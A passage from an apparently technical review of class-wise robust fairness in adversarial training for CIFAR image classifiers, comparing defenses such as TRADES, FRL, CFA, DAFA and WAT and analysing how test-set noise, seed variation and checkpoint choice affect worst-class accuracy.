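where $p_y$ is the reliability of the sturdy feature, η (0.4 in their example, and unrelated to WAT's η) is how informative the weak feature is, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Raising w from 1 to 2 increases robust accuracy from 62.9% to 80.5% for the easy class and from 53.2% to 66.4% for the hard one. Both classes improve, but the gap between them grows from 9.7 to 14.1 points. Clean accuracy rises by about three points for the easy class and falls by 1.5 for the hard one.

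Real networks behave similarly once training is strong enough. Lee and colleagues varied β, the weight of the robustness term in TRADES. From β = 1 to β = 3, average robust accuracy rose from 43.70% to 48.64% and worst-class robust accuracy from 16.00% to 21.10%. From β = 3 to β = 9, the average rose by another 1.2 points, but the worst class lost 0.2 points under attack and 7.6 points on clean images. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues varied β, easy classes gained robustness and lost little clean accuracy, while birds, cats and deer gained little robustness and lost much more clean accuracy.

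Training budget size has a less consistent effect. In Wei and colleagues' tests, budgets above 8/255 hurt the hard classes only at the networks' peak, but made every class more robust in the final epochs. They attribute the late improvement to less overfitting. An overfitted network resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones. This may explain why FRL can help weak classes by giving them larger budgets, while CFA helps them with smaller ones.

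### When a transfer is worth accepting

A transfer makes sense if errors on the weakest class do more harm than errors on the others. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* gives the example of a traffic system that is robust on inanimate objects but less so on humans. Suppose a successful attack on the weakest class is r times as harmful as one on any other class, and attacks are equally common across classes. A transfer then reduces the total harm whenever the other classes lose fewer than r points for each point the weakest gains. This means r must be above 1.8 for DAFA and above 5.2 or 12.3 for FRL, depending on FRL's schedule. The builder of a pedestrian detector might well accept either method's trade-off. If the attacker always targets the weakest class, any gain there helps, whatever the other classes lose.

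These defenses choose which class to help by its accuracy or loss, not by how harmful its errors are, so the weakest class may not be the one that matters most. If a traffic system's weakest class were cyclists, and it often mistook them for pedestrians, DAFA would reduce robustness for the pedestrian class to protect cyclists, because the two classes are similar.

Wei and colleagues remark that FRL's lower overall robustness could itself be seen as unfair to the other classes. A defense that only shifts robustness between classes offers nothing that a simple class weight didn't already. To be an improvement, it has to raise the weakest class by the same amount while taking less robustness from the others than existing methods do. The clearest test is to compare defenses with the same average accuracy, which Li and Liu's AutoAttack results on ResNet-18 allow. WAT and the two versions of FRL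 all averaged about 46%, but WAT's weakest class was at least four points more accurate than FRL's. WAT therefore shifts robustness to the weakest class more efficiently than FRL, although plain TRADES still classified 260 more attacked images correctly than WAT.

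## How much of a gain could be chance or checkpoint choice

Many of the defenses compared so far differ in score by only a few dozen test images, and chance can produce differences of that size. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 cat photographs, and a different 1,000 would give a somewhat different score. Two runs of the same recipe also produce different networks, because each run starts from random weights and uses the training images in random order. Stopping a run a few epochs earlier also gives a different network.

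### What 1,000 test images can resolve

Suppose a network withstands an attack on a share p of all possible images of a class. Its score on n test images scatters around p with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a class at 30% accuracy with 1,000 test images, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so roughly 95% of scores would fall within 2.8 points of the true value. The average over all 10,000 images has a standard error of only 0.5 points. A CIFAR-100 class at 2% accuracy has 100 test images, and its standard error of 1.4 points is nearly as large as its score.

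The measured difference between two models includes the sampling error of both. In Li and Liu's tests under AutoAttack, WAT's worst-class accuracy was 0.9 points higher than that of cost-sensitive learning. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of that lead would be 2.0 points, and two equally robust models would differ by at least 0.9 points about two thirds of the time. But WAT's 5.7-point lead in average accuracy, with a standard error of 0.7, is far too large to be due to chance.

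But the two models faced the same images, which allows a sharper test. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of images on which only WAT withstands the attack and c the number on which only cost-sensitive learning does. The lead is (b − c)/n, and if the models are equally good, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

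Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 417 of the 1,000 images, which gives the same standard error of 2.0 points. Similar models disagree less often. The standard error would be 1.4 points with 200 disagreements and 1.0 with 100.

Even so, WAT's nine-image lead is too small to be statistically significant. In an exact McNemar's test, a nine-image lead reaches the usual 5% level only if the models disagree on at most 17 images, with WAT right on 13 and the other model right on four. Two separately trained networks almost certainly disagree on more than that. Pairing also works only if both models have the same weakest class, and it requires per-image results, which tables of accuracies don't provide.

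WAT also led cost-sensitive learning on the larger network, by 1.3 points. That makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation, but the experiment used the same test images, so the lead could still be due to a lucky test set.

### Why the weakest class scores too low

The lowest measured class accuracy tends to fall below the true accuracy of the weakest class, because the class that scores lowest is often both weak and tested on images that happened to be hard for it. The effect is negligible when one class is far weaker than the others, since that class scores lowest whichever test images are drawn. It grows when several classes have similarly low accuracy. The table shows the expected error, calculated with a normal approximation, when some classes share a true accuracy of 30% and all the others are much stronger.

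| Classes tied at 30% | Expected lowest score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 28.8% | −1.2 points |
| 5 | 28.3% | −1.7 points |
| 10 | 27.8% | −2.2 points |

This bias understates the gain from a truly fair model. If a baseline has a single weak class at 22% and a defense brings all ten classes to exactly 30%, the true gain is eight points, but the expected measured gain is only 5.8. The bias may also have put cost-sensitive learning at a disadvantage in its comparison with WAT. Its class accuracies had a standard deviation of 5.2 points under CW, against 12.1 for WAT, so it probably had more classes close to its lowest accuracy.

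The bias is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer test images per class. A network with a true accuracy of 25% on every class would have an expected worst-class score of about 15%. If its true accuracy were 5% on every class, the expected worst-class score would be 0.6%, and the worst class would usually have zero or one correctly classified image.

An evaluator can reduce the bias by using half of the test images to find the weakest class and the other half to score it. If all ten classes had a true accuracy of 30%, the expected score would then be exactly 30%. However, the standard error rises from about 1.4 points to 2.0, and the score is slightly too high on average when the class chosen from the first half isn't quite the weakest.

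The number of classes also matters in training. Li and Liu prove a bound on how much higher the weakest class's loss can be on new images than on the training images. One of its terms is

$$3B\sqrt{\frac{C\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where B is the largest possible loss, C the number of classes, N the number of training images and δ the probability that the bound fails. The corresponding term for the average loss has no C. With 50,000 training images and δ at 5%, the term is 6% of the maximum loss for ten classes and 18% for 100. The proof applies a one-class bound to every class at once without allowing for the number of chances to fail. Correcting this replaces log(2/δ) with log(2C/δ) and raises the two figures to 7% and 27%.

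### Variation between training runs

Lee and colleagues trained with three random seeds because class accuracies vary more than averages do. On CIFAR-10, they report a spread of 1.0 to 1.3 points in worst-class robust accuracy for most methods, and 0.1 to 0.3 points in the average. If the ten classes each varied independently by 1.2 points, their average would vary by about 0.4. The smaller observed spread suggests that gains in some classes partly offset losses in others, as would happen if each run placed the boundary between cats and dogs slightly differently.

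These spreads don't include the error from using a limited set of test images, because every run was tested on the same ones. More seeds give a better estimate of how a training recipe performs on those 1,000 cat images, but not of how it would perform on others.

CFA's worst-class spread in the same table is 0.04 points, less than half an image. Five checkpoints would give that spread if four classified 276 images correctly and the fifth 277. Three separately trained networks would be unlikely to have such similar accuracy, so the figure may come from late epochs of a single run. In five independent runs, Wei and colleagues found spreads of 0.4 points for CFA, 0.5 for TRADES and 2.0 for FRL, all at the best checkpoint.

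Weight averaging removes much of this variation. When Lee and colleagues added ordinary averaging to TRADES on CFA's schedule, the worst-class spread fell from 1.69 to 0.41 points. With DAFA, it fell from 0.77 to 0.11 points.

On CIFAR-100 the spread is as large as the differences between methods. TRADES has a worst-class accuracy of 1.33% with a spread of 0.94, which fits three networks that got zero, two and two images right. DAFA's 2.33% with a spread of 0.47 fits two, two and three. DAFA's advantage could therefore come from one TRADES network scoring zero by chance.

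### Swings between epochs

The choice of epoch can matter more than the choice of seed. Wei and colleagues measured a network's robustness after every epoch of ordinary adversarial training. Between epochs 101 and 120, many neighboring checkpoints differed by nearly ten points on the worst class but by less than one point in average accuracy.

In that run, average robust accuracy peaked at 53.2% at epoch 108, when the worst class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the worst class was at 28.1%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average, as earlier work commonly did, would have made worst-class accuracy 4.6 points lower than choosing the later one. That difference is about the same as CFA's gain over TRADES in Wei and colleagues' own AutoAttack tests.

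Both checkpoints were tested on the same images, so the swing reflects a real change in the network. The network from epoch 110 would probably do better on its weakest class in deployment. However, it is hard to identify such an epoch without using the test images, and choosing by test score also favors epochs that happen to suit those particular images.

Held-out training images only partly solve this problem. CFA's selective averaging checks its 20% threshold on only 100 held-out images per class, which gives a standard error of four points at that accuracy. A network whose true worst-class accuracy is 24% would fail the check about one time in seven. On CIFAR-100, WAT has only 30 held-out images per class, but it uses their loss instead of their accuracy. Loss is a finer measure because it changes even when no prediction does.

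### Checkpoint rules in the main papers

The main papers choose their checkpoints by different rules.

| Rule | Where it appears | Likely effect on the worst-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average robust accuracy | Earlier adversarial training | May land on a very unfair epoch |
| Highest sum, or mean, of average and worst-class accuracy | CFA, and the soft-label experiment behind ABSLD | Close to a peak |
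| Last epoch | CFA, as a second result | Lower, because of overfitting |
| Mean of the last five epochs | DAFA and TRIX | Close to a typical late epoch |
| Lowest worst-class loss on held-out images | WAT | A noisy choice, but independent of the test images |

Zhao and colleagues still used CFA's checkpoint-selection rule in 2025. The rule weights average and worst-class accuracy equally, but worst-class accuracy varies much more between epochs, so the rule mostly picks an epoch where it is high. If worst-class accuracy varies around a steady level with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 20 epochs will be about 3.7 points above a typical one. Applying the rule to both models doesn't cancel this advantage if one fluctuates more. CFA averages its weights, so its accuracy fluctuates less and has lower peaks, and the rule probably favors plain TRADES over CFA.

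Lee and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 105 of 110, so the network changes little over the last five epochs. Their reporting rule describes a typical network rather than one that happened to score well. They made an exception for FRL, a competing method, and reported its best result, which favored FRL.

The model selection formula in Li and Liu's WAT algorithm takes the lowest loss of each class over all epochs and then the highest of those, which identifies a class rather than a network. They presumably meant the epoch whose worst class had the lowest loss. They applied model selection to every method, but on CIFAR-10 they tuned WAT more, choosing its η from six values while keeping the original papers' settings for FRL and cost-sensitive learning. Trying six settings makes a lucky result more likely, although Li and Liu did not pick the setting with the highest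 worst-class score under AutoAttack.

CFA's gain over TRADES shrinks from 4.8 points at the best checkpoint to 3.0 at the last. CFA leads FRL by 1.1 points at the best checkpoint, with a standard error of 0.9 over five runs, but FRL leads by 1.6 points at the last checkpoint, with a standard error of 0.4. On these test images, FRL's lead at the last checkpoint is therefore more reliable than CFA's lead at the best one.

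### Which gains exceed the noise

The next table covers worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 for small networks under strong attacks. Its error estimates combine the error from the test images with the variation between runs. Li and Liu published one figure per model, so the calculation assumes a single run with a spread of 1.2 points, as in Lee and colleagues' results. The usual threshold for ruling out chance is a gain about twice the combined error, which is a ratio of two.

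| Comparison | Source | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFA over TRADES | DAFA paper | 9.2 points | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| WAT over TRADES | WAT paper | 8.4 points | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Cost-sensitive learning over TRADES | WAT paper | 7.5 points | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| CFA over TRADES | CFA paper | 4.8 points | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| FRL over TRADES | WAT paper | 4.4 points | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| CFA over TRADES with ordinary averaging | CFA paper | 2.3 points | 2.0 | 1.2 |
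| DAFA over WAT | DAFA paper | 2.0 points | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| WAT over cost-sensitive learning | WAT paper | 0.9 points | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The standard errors treat the two models as if they had been tested on different images, so they are probably too large. If the ratio is below two, the gain may still be real, but the published accuracies aren't enough to establish it.

The gains of DAFA, WAT and cost-sensitive learning over TRADES are well beyond the noise, and TRIX's 9.5-point gain over TRADES is similar in size. ABSLD's 5.1-point gain is about 2.5 standard errors, counting only the error from the test images. CFA's gain over plain TRADES also passes the threshold, but the part beyond ordinary weight averaging does not. That part recurred across five runs, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it. A paired test could settle whether the choice of test images does.

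FRL's gain falls short in this single comparison, but it was positive in all five studies that used a strong attack. Those studies trained their own networks, so lucky training is an implausible explanation. But they all used the same CIFAR-10 test images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. BAT's worst-class accuracy was lower than that of TRADES in both independent re-runs, by about 1.6 standard errors in one and 2.8 in the other.

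Differences between the better defenses are mostly too small to rank them. DAFA's lead over WAT is less than one standard error, and TRIX's 2.4-point lead over DAFA is slightly more than one. FAIR-TAT's 1.9-point gain over TRADES is also about one standard error, and it was measured under PGD, a weaker attack.

On CIFAR-100, no gain in the single weakest class exceeds the noise. For the weakest tenth of classes, ABSLD gains 2.4 points over TRADES under AutoAttack. That is about 2.6 standard errors, though the standard error again leaves out variation between runs. On STL-10, the DAFA paper reports a three-point gain, which is promising but not established because it is about 1.7 standard errors.
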